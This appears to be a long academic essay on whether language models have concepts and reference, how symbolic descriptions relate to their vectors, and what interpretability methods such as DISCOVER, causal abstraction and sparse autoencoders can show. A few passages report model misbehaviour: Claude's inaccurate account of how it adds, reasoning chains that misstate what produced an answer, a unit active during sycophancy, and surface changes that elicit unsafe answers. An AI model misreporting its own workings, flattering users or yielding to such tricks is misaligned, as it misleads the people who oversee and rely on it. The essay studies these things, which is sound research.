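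People also misapply their own concepts. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his ankles has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong if he means by "arthritis" what everyone else does. If he means some wider ailment that also occurs in thighs, he might be right. Burge thought we should give the patient's word its usual meaning, partly because he would accept the doctor's correction.

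The patient shows that someone can have a concept and still misapply it, but he gets many other things right about arthritis, and his mistake has an obvious explanation. The same two conditions seem reasonable for models. An interpreter can attribute a concept to a model if the model applies it correctly over a wide enough range and something other than lacking the concept explains most of the exceptions. The explanation might be the order of the training text, the rarity of the fact or the difficulty of detecting rhymes from tokens. Davidson's interpreter treats a human speaker's mistakes similarly. The failures in the reversal curse are easy to explain this way, because they follow the order of training and vanish when the fact is in the prompt. The failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found in recognising examples are a more serious problem. If a model accepts and rejects the same example,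 and neither wording nor any other condition predicts which, the only explanation left is that it has no settled way of applying the word.

Even then, the model's sentences could have a determinate meaning. If its words inherit their meaning from English, as externalists and Stone and Stojnić hold, "These lines rhyme" is true or false whether or not the model applies "rhyme" consistently. Consistency matters more for whether the model itself has the concept of rhyme, and so for whether we can explain a false sentence by saying the model took the lines to rhyme.

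### Does reference come in degrees?

A model's grasp of a word can be more or less stable, and one might conclude that reference also comes in degrees. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) gives an account of reference that could seem to support this. Rhee objects to picturing reference as a hook that joins one word to one object. We can't see such hooks in other people. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can describe it, tell it from other places, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile.

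Profiles differ between people and between occasions. "Paris" may call up the Louvre in one conversation and the French government in another. Students who follow the same physics lesson may rely on a diagram, on the algebra or on the memory of an experiment, and still understand one another. Communication needs only "enough overlap, coordination, and correction" among people's profiles. In Rhee's view, language models have no perceptions or memories from which to build a profile, but training on human text can give them a derivative one. A model that connects the Louvre with Paris and not Berlin, and distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, has at least part of what we look for when we judge that a person is referring to the city. Rhee's argument is conceptual and relies on other researchers' experiments.

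On Rhee's account, profiles can be richer or poorer and can overlap more or less, but this doesn't make reference a matter of degree, and Rhee doesn't claim that it does. Someone who associates Paris only with the Eiffel Tower has a thin profile, but she refers to the whole city, just as Luke referred to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. According to Rhee, variation between profiles shows neither that "Paris" lacks reference nor that it refers to something different each time. Rhee also treats the difference between people and models as one of kind, between reference that rests on perception and memory and reference that a system derives from text. It may be vague how much overlap is enough for reference, but that doesn't mean there is such a thing as partly referring.

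The philosopher Hartry Field gave a more direct argument for something like degrees. In 1973 he proposed that a word can partially denote each of two things when nothing settles which one it stands for. A sentence containing the word is then true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both. Suppose a model recommends a weekend in "Paris" but mixes French museums with Texan motels, and nothing in the prompt or the model determines which city is meant. On Field's proposal, "Paris has an Eiffel Tower" would be true, because the town in Texas has a replica. "Paris is in Europe" would be neither true nor false.

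## How do symbolic descriptions of a model relate to its vectors?

After processing the sentences "Sita lives in Delhi" and "Maya lives in Lima", a model must keep some record of who lives where. We might describe this record symbolically as LIVES-IN(Sita, Delhi) and LIVES-IN(Maya, Lima), with a slot for the person and a slot for the place, but the model has only vectors. If the model then outputs that Maya lives in Delhi, we might say that it put the wrong city in Maya's place slot. This explains the mistake only if the model's vectors implement slots, or something close enough to them.

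### Three positions

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have it, since it could learn to handle one sentence and not the other. They held that a systematic network must be implementing a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. The symbols would then be the real mechanism of thought, with the network as the hardware.

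Paul Smolensky defended a different view in the same year. He held that only the subsymbolic description, in terms of activities and weights, is exact, and that symbolic rules approximate it much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are accurate enough for billiard balls but not for electrons, and we need quantum mechanics to explain why they work where they do.

Others wanted to drop symbols from theories of the mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. At one stage it added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do when they say "goed", though nobody had given it that rule. On this view, a rule is at best a rough summary of what the network does. McClelland and colleagues later called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

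In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, call these positions implementationalism, limitivism and eliminativism. They favor limitivism.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that we can no longer use systematic behaviour to decide between the positions. Language models write sentences with new grammatical structures and combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. People once took such abilities as evidence of symbols in the mind, but networks now have them too. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols belong to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which specifies the problem a system solves. The algorithmic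 level specifies how the system solves it. The grammar of English could describe which sentences a model has learned to produce, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a rule of grammar. We have to look at the vectors to find out whether anything does.

### How a vector can keep words in order

The simplest way to represent a sentence with vectors is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) in either order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" also contain the same verb, so they get the same vector, though they mean different things.

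Smolensky's solution, which he set out in full in 1990, was to combine each word with its position before adding. He called the word the filler and the position the role. Each role gets a vector too, for example (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is a grid that contains every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. For "cats" as subject, the top row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 1, and the bottom row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 1. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences come out as follows, with a slash between the rows of each grid:

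| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 4, −2 / 3, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 3 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

The sums now differ. No number in them stands for cats or for the subject, since every number mixes contributions from both words. But we can still get the words back. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply each row by the subject's vector, add up the results, and divide by 2, which is the subject vector multiplied by itself in the same way:

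(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1, 3 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ 2 = (2, 4) ÷ 2 = (1, 2)

This is the vector for "cats". The same steps with the object's vector give (6, 2) ÷ 2 = (3, 1), which is the vector for "dogs". For the second sentence, the subject's vector gives "dogs".

McCoy and colleagues call this procedure unbinding. It works here because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the object contributes nothing when we recover the subject. More generally, exact recovery requires only that no role vector be a combination of the others. Two dimensions have room for just two such roles. If we add the verb with the role vector (1, 0), the same procedure for the subject returns the vector for "cats" plus half the vector for "chase". The result may still be closer to "cats" than to any other word, but it is no longer exact, and the errors grow as we add more words to the same space. McCoy and colleagues note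 that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice when the roles overlap.

Tensor products show that a network could represent symbolic structure using only vectors. They were proposed as a way to design networks. Nobody designs today's language models this way, so researchers need experiments to find out whether training has produced anything similar.

### Replacing a model's vectors with an equation

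McCoy and colleagues started with small networks made up of two parts. An encoder turns a list of letters into a single vector, and a decoder turns the vector into another list, for example the same letters in reverse. Ten copies of one such network learned to reverse lists perfectly, so the vector had to contain every letter and its position somehow. A method called DISCOVER tests whether it does so with tensor products:

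1. The researchers choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left.
2. They train a separate model that can compute only W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ its role. W and b resize, stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training adjusts all of these until the results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They give the results to the network's original decoder, and count how often it produces the whole list correctly.

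If the decoder still works, the equation has replaced everything the encoder did. The equation can fail, because it is much more restricted than the network. Counting positions only from the left failed on the reversing networks, but counting from both ends, so that a letter might be second from the left and third from the right, gave at least 99.98 per cent accuracy in all ten copies. Across four kinds of network and three tasks, the average accuracy of this hypothesis was never below 97.3 per cent. A hypothesis that identified positions by the neighbouring letters did worse, although it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the equation doesn't succeed just because it has many numbers to adjust. For networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter, an equation that ignored order also worked fairly well.

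The researchers then applied DISCOVER to seven language models whose weights are public: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. A language model has a vector for each token rather than one for the whole sentence, so they used the vector for the full stop, by which point the model has processed all the words. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave it the vector computed from the equation instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right with either vector. For lists of words, it did about as well with the equation's vector as with the original. For more complicated sentences, describing each word by its position from both ends of the sentence worked better than describing it by its grammatical role, so the full stop's vector seems to encode word order more than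 grammar. These results show that the structure is present in all seven models and that a new decoder can use it, but the models themselves might not.

To find out, McCoy and colleagues studied one of the seven models more closely. They gave GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, six tasks in four domains where people have traditionally used symbols. In arithmetic, it had to evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it had to choose a conclusion that followed from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters". In code, it had to predict what a short Python program would return. In language, it had to turn active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions. GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the logic problems and 94 per cent of the passives right, and over 96 per cent on each of the other tasks.

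This time, vectors computed from the equation replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors for the whole of each problem, in every layer, and the model produced its answer from the replacements. Under the best hypothesis, the roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each token's vector recorded that token and all the earlier ones. With these replacements, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 per cent of its usual level on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

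However, the equation relied on labels from a program the researchers wrote, which analysed each problem and marked which word was the subject and which the object. The result therefore shows how GPT-OSS stores the analysis of a sentence, but not how it produces that analysis. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. They also point out that an equation that fits the model may contain distinctions the model lacks. For example, an equation that counted positions from both ends would still fit a network that recorded them only from the left. A good fit also doesn't show whether the model uses tensor products or one of several related schemes for binding fillers to roles, because these are all special cases of the equation.

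### Moving "clever" from the poet to the spy

If the model's vectors are sums of parts, we should be able to take out one part and put in another. Given the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet", McCoy and colleagues changed GPT-OSS's vectors like this:

edited vector = original vector − vector for "clever" as object's adjective + vector for "clever" as subject's adjective

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98 per cent of the time. Edits that moved a whole relative clause, such as "who the painter advised", worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even when a verb had to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8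 per cent of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent.

These edits are stronger evidence than the replacements because they test whether the model uses the parts that the equation identifies. The researchers could usually replace one word with another by changing only that word's vectors, but to move a word into a different role, they had to change other words' vectors too. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

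An edit might move "clever" to another place in the word order without affecting the grammar. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

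In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases such as "behind the tutor", the wrong edit worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while the right one worked at least 94 per cent of the time. The contrast was less clear with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked 61 per cent of the time in one condition. GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical structure in these tasks, but it apparently doesn't separate structure from word order as cleanly as a syntax tree would.

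### Combinations the equation has not met

A model could also have one unanalysed vector for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". This would distinguish the two sentences about cats and dogs, and the equation could fit such a model. But the model would not be systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, since nothing would connect the two vectors as representations of cats.

McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations when they fitted the equation. For example, they might fit it using sentences with "scientist" only in other positions, then test whether it produces the right vectors for sentences with "scientist" as the subject. It can do so only if the model builds its vectors for words in that position in a regular way. Without any such regularity, assigning n unfamiliar words to the remaining positions at random would be right once in n! attempts, or one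 time in six for three words. The equation did far better than this for nearly all the networks, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. In the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings, which withheld two combinations, guessing would score 50 per cent. The equation scored 43 per cent on arithmetic and between 94 and 100 per cent on the other five tasks.

For sentences in three of the language models, the equation worked on new combinations only if its training penalised unnecessary dimensions. Without the penalty, its accuracy was zero. The penalty doesn't seem to create regularity where there is none, because the equation still failed on new combinations in a network built to store every combination separately.

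The equation generalises to combinations that weren't used to fit it, but most of them probably appeared in GPT-OSS's training data. This may explain why networks that store information regularly can still be bad at using familiar words in new ways. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form regular vectors only for the combinations it had to process in training. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematic thought, though much of what the network learns may still be systematic.

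### Rules about arbitrary words

DISCOVER describes how a model stores structure, while *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model applies a rule. The researchers gave Meta's Llama3-70B puzzles that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "cup lamp cup" and "tree shoe tree", for example, "fish door" should continue with "fish". They chose the tokens at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

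They found three groups of attention heads, the units within each layer that control which earlier tokens to draw information from. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in each example and mark each one as an A or a B, depending on which of the others it matches. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict the next item will be an A. Heads in the later layers then look up which token is the A in the current puzzle and output "fish". The process resembles a program that works with variables and fills in their values at the end.

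The evidence for the marks comes from pairs of examples such as "cup lamp cup" (ABA) and "lamp cup cup" (ABB). Both end in "cup", but it is the A in the first and the B in the second. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity at this position from one prompt into the other, the model became more likely to give the answer that fits the other pattern. The output of the early heads also depended more on a token's role than on which token it was. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models depends on symbolic mechanisms. They have good evidence for this in one simple task, but that task requires abstract variables, and much of what a chatbot does may not require them.

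*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), a follow-up study, shows that a network can also learn such a task without variables. Li and Webb trained small networks on the same two patterns, using different training sets. In some sets, any word could be an A or a B. In others, each word was always one or the other, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were As. Both kinds of network did almost perfectly on new puzzles like those in their training sets.

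Li and Webb then replaced the internal mark for A with the mark for B. The network switched to the other pattern's answer 98 per cent of the time if the words had been free to take either role, and almost never if their roles had been fixed. When they reversed the roles of the words, networks with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a larger vocabulary handled the reversal.

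More varied training made symbolic mechanisms more likely. With 100 words, replacing the mark changed the answer 5 per cent of the time in networks trained on two patterns and 95 per cent of the time in those trained on ten. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism if Li and Webb trained them for much longer. The architecture mattered much less, and even simple networks without attention developed similar mechanisms. Networks trained on a binding task like the one about Sita and Maya did too.

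These experiments are a problem for any position that treats all networks alike, because two networks with the same architecture and scores can differ in whether they use anything like a symbol. A large language model is trained on very varied text, but a few words nearly always occur in one role. The model may therefore use a general mechanism for most words and role-specific associations for those few.

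### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route carries a 1, unlike the method most people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

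When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums. Its explanation correctly shows that the answer is 95, but is false as a report of what happened inside Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these routes in a simplified substitute for the model that represents the model's activity as patterns people can interpret. They then tested parts of the account by changing those patterns in the model itself. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Whether such an account can be the only correct one is a separate question, but the schoolbook method looks like the wrong description of how this model adds, even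 though it gives the right answers.

The case is weaker evidence against symbols in general, though it is often taken as such. The rule about last digits is exact and applies to both 36 + 59 and 76 + 19. The same pattern was also active when Claude had to predict the year a journal volume appeared, which involves adding the volume number to the year the journal began. An implementationalist could say that Claude runs a symbolic program that we didn't expect. The estimate is harder to fit into such a program because it represents both numbers only approximately.

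McCoy and colleagues could replace GPT-OSS's vectors for arithmetic problems with an equation, but this doesn't show that GPT-OSS does arithmetic more symbolically than Claude. The equation only adds up a separate contribution from each number and sign. It can record that a problem contains a 7 and a −6 and where they are, but it can't multiply them, because it has no term that depends on both. GPT-OSS must have done the multiplication itself, after the researchers replaced its vectors. The findings about the two models are therefore compatible, since a model can store a problem in a symbolic form and solve it by estimating.

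Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the schoolbook method may correctly describe that text. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it can use the written 1 in the next step. McCoy and colleagues' prompts made GPT-OSS skip this stage. Written reasoning divides a problem into smaller steps, but the model still uses vectors to get from "6 + 9" to "15".

### Where a symbolic approximation should break down

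If a network implements a symbol system exactly, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect of a systematic network, its mistakes should come from a wrong rule or from a failure to carry out a correct one. A wrong rule would affect every case of the same form, whatever the words. Failures to carry out a correct rule should become more common as problems get longer and need more memory, just as people struggle with "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" though they know the grammar. Word frequency and spelling should have much less effect on the network's mistakes.

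Language models don't fit this pattern very well. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, and that the statistics of the training text can interfere with systematic reasoning. A defender of symbols can reply that people make similar mistakes. For example, both people and models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when they know something about its subject. Such errors show that a system doesn't run on symbols alone, but it might still use them.

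Someone who wants to drop symbols would expect errors to follow the training data. Rumelhart and McClelland's network made some mistakes that no rule of English would explain. For example, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Li and Webb's networks with fixed roles and few words also failed as this view predicts, because they continued to treat words as they had in training. The view has more trouble explaining success, because if roles were only a loose way of talking about GPT-OSS, it would be surprising that subtracting "clever" from one role and adding it to another changes the output just as the roles predict.

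If Smolensky is right, a symbolic description of a model will work in ordinary conditions and fail in particular places. One is where a vector has to hold too much. When three roles share two dimensions, asking for the subject returns "cats" mixed with some of "chase", and a model that stored sentences this way would sometimes output a word close to the mixture. We could work out the correct answer from the symbolic description, but we would need the vectors to predict which wrong answer to expect. We should also expect failures with combinations that were rare in training, and in tasks where an estimate is usually good enough. Ordinary language may be another such place, because much of it doesn't follow strict rules. McCoy and colleagues' study provides little evidence about this, because a simple program could do all of its tasks perfectly.

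McCoy and colleagues think their results favour Smolensky's view, partly because the edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90 per cent of the time. This is weak support, since some edits may have failed because the equation described the model slightly inaccurately. Their more interesting argument comes from a decoder that reconstructed sentences from the full stop's vector in GPT-OSS's middle layer. The decoder had trained only on the model's own vectors, yet on complicated sentences it was right 71 per cent of the time with those and 96 per cent of the time with the equation's versions. The researchers infer that the model has an imperfect version of a symbolic structure, which the equation makes exact. But the full stop's vector probably also carries other information, such as the topic or what might come next. The equation leaves this out, which could make the words easier to read even if the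 model had stored them exactly. To support Smolensky's view more directly, someone would have to show that the model's own mistakes are the ones that mixed-up vectors would produce. McCoy and colleagues leave the study of such deviations to future work.

For now, a symbolic explanation of an error has to be justified task by task. Suppose a model that answers without written reasoning says that 36 + 59 is 85. A teacher would say that it forgot to carry the 1. Another explanation, if the model adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, is that it got the last digit right but estimated the sum too low. The two explanations lead to different predictions for 31 + 54, which needs no carrying. A pupil who forgets to carry will get the correct answer, 85, while a model with a poor estimate might say 75 or 95. Asking the model what went wrong may not help, because it could describe a forgotten carry in either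 case.

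## Does looking inside a model settle what it represents?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition when it had actually added another way, so a model's account of itself can be wrong. Researchers can check such an account because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them. Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only observe behaviour, they might therefore be able to use internal states to choose between interpretations that fit the same behaviour.

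### A log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes using a system's mechanisms to work out its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or expecting that something is the case, or wanting it to be. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which KILL and HUMANS are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is war.

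Chalmers therefore asks for a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a model's computation and surroundings and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the list might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The list could never be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It would have to include only the active or most important attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether models have minds, Chalmers allows generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

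Most theories of representation appeal to the information a state carries, its use in producing behaviour, or both. Chalmers thinks that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate.

Causal tracing relies on how a model uses its internal activity. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They corrupted the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped giving this answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last step before the output, a middle layer mattered most. After they edited this layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people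 who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed the model's responses to one form of words, which is less than changing a belief about where the tower is.

Researchers test whether a model's vectors carry information about something by training a classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the vectors. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to recover which squares held black or white pieces. This correlation doesn't show that the network uses the information, so the researchers also changed the activity for a black piece on one square to the activity for a white one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, because the same activity carries information about the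 pieces and affects the network's moves.

Chalmers finds both methods too narrow for thought logging. They test only propositions that a researcher has thought of in advance. A probe also needs training examples with known answers, which are easy to get for a board game but not for most of what a chatbot discusses. Neither method extends to goals in any obvious way. Written chains of reasoning are already in sentences and sometimes mention goals, but they can be inaccurate about what led to an answer and omit much of it.

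### Too many falsehoods to interpret?

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models hallucinate because nothing inside them corresponds to a proposition. He holds that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only sentences and propositions can be true or false. His main objection to Chalmers draws on the principle of charity, Davidson's view that we can treat a creature as having beliefs only if most of them are consistent and true by our standards. Mácha argues that models fail this condition because falsehood is so pervasive in their outputs. He rejects the reply that people make mistakes too, because a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that the person can justify, while a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical mechanism.

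The evidence on factual recall doesn't support the claim about pervasive falsehood, at least for recent models. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 could directly recall most of the facts it had stored, and an interpreter could identify its errors against that background. A shared mechanism for correct and incorrect outputs isn't decisive either, since a person's accurate and inaccurate memories may also come from one process of recall. Chalmers suggests judging topic by topic. Consistently correct answers suggest a true belief, and a stable wrong answer suggests a false one. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model has no stable belief on that topic. He compares this condition to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

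Mácha also objects to looking for propositions in a model's middle layers. He thinks these layers take shape when developers fine-tune and edit a finished model. But Meng and colleagues traced "Paris" to a middle layer before they edited anything, and "middle" only means that the layer sits between input and output. Mácha would prefer to give simple propositions their own representations in a model's basic vectors, though he accepts that nobody knows whether this is feasible. Even if it were, something would have to make a vector reserved for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" stand for that proposition, just as something has to make the vector for "Madrid" stand for the city.

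### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a whole computation. Researchers write a simple algorithm and try to map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. If the mapping is right, changing a state should have the same effect as changing the variable it maps to.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The correct answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm first records whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), and then checks whether L and R are the same. The test goes like this:

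1. Choose a mapping that assigns one part of the network's state to L and another part to R.
2. Run the network on A, A, B, B. L and R are both true, so the answer should be "yes".
3. Run it on C, D, E, E, where L is false, and save the part of the state assigned to L.
4. Run it on A, A, B, B again, but put in the saved part. L is now false and R is true, so the answer should change to "no".
5. Repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

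Usually a computer searches for a linear mapping, so the part of the state assigned to L can consist of directions that run across many neurons rather than a particular set of neurons. A perfect score means that the network's answers change just as they would if it were running the algorithm, so it would be natural to conclude that it is.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such methods lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidates. The first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true,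 or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that passed the swapping test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network. So in both directions, neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

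Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

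Some of these explanations may be compatible. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only activity above 1.5, it computes AND. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the neuron is counting inputs. Similarly, a network with spare neurons might compute the same thing in two places, in which case both circuits exist. The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile if each is supposed to be the way the network gets its answer.

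### Mappings that fit anything

A linear mapping can only stretch, rotate and combine the numbers in a state, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly to any network, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
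- different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no information about the input is lost;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The reason is roughly that if a state preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from it. The mapping can then do whatever the algorithm would do with that input and select a state that leads to the required output. The mapping is then doing the computation that the test attributes to the network.

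The second and third conditions may not hold exactly in real models, but the experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. In networks trained on the matching task, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored L and R. But flexible non-linear mappings were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. Even an untrained network with random weights passed more than 80 per cent of the swaps.

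Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that order to pick the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible mappings could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models, and they aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model has no method for picking the right name, so perfect alignment is not enough to show that a model uses one.

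These mappings failed when the test sentences contained names that were not used to fit them, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names. In the matching task, one algorithm also stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited set of examples or that it will work on new ones.

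### Is there one correct list of concepts?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vector from a much longer list of units, almost all of which are zero at any moment. Researchers can use one without choosing an algorithm or a proposition in advance. In the best-known example, which Chalmers discusses, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet. It turned vectors of somewhat more than 10,000 numbers into 34 million units, only about a hundred of them active at a time. One unit was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

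There are reasons to doubt that these units are the model's own concepts, and so that interpretation should start from them. Fewer than half seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The bridge unit also responded to other bridges. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, just as a person can be rude without having a concept of rudeness. Only just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units, and Chalmers thinks a larger autoencoder might have found more. If so, the list of units depends partly on how many the researchers allowed.

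A small example shows why there may be no uniquely correct list. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and we have the direction (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (1, 1) for "red square". Then

(2, 3) = 2 × red + 3 × square = 2 × red square + 1 × square

Both descriptions are exact, and both use two units. Preferring few active units means describing the vector (1, 1) as "red square" rather than "red" plus "square", even if the rest of the model handles colour and shape separately. With 34 million directions in a space of about 10,000 dimensions, far more such alternatives are possible. We would have better reason to believe in a canonical set of units if autoencoders of different sizes, with different random starting weights, consistently learned the same ones. Amplifying the bridge unit shows that its direction affects the output, but other nearby directions, or combinations of them,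 might have much the same effect.

### Rotating the vectors

It is also possible to change all of a layer's vectors without changing anything the model outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a circuit computes the same function if we change the coordinates of an internal variable and adjust the functions around it to match. If h is a vector, W the weights that the next layer applies to it, and R a rotation, then

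(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = W(R⁻¹R)h = Wh

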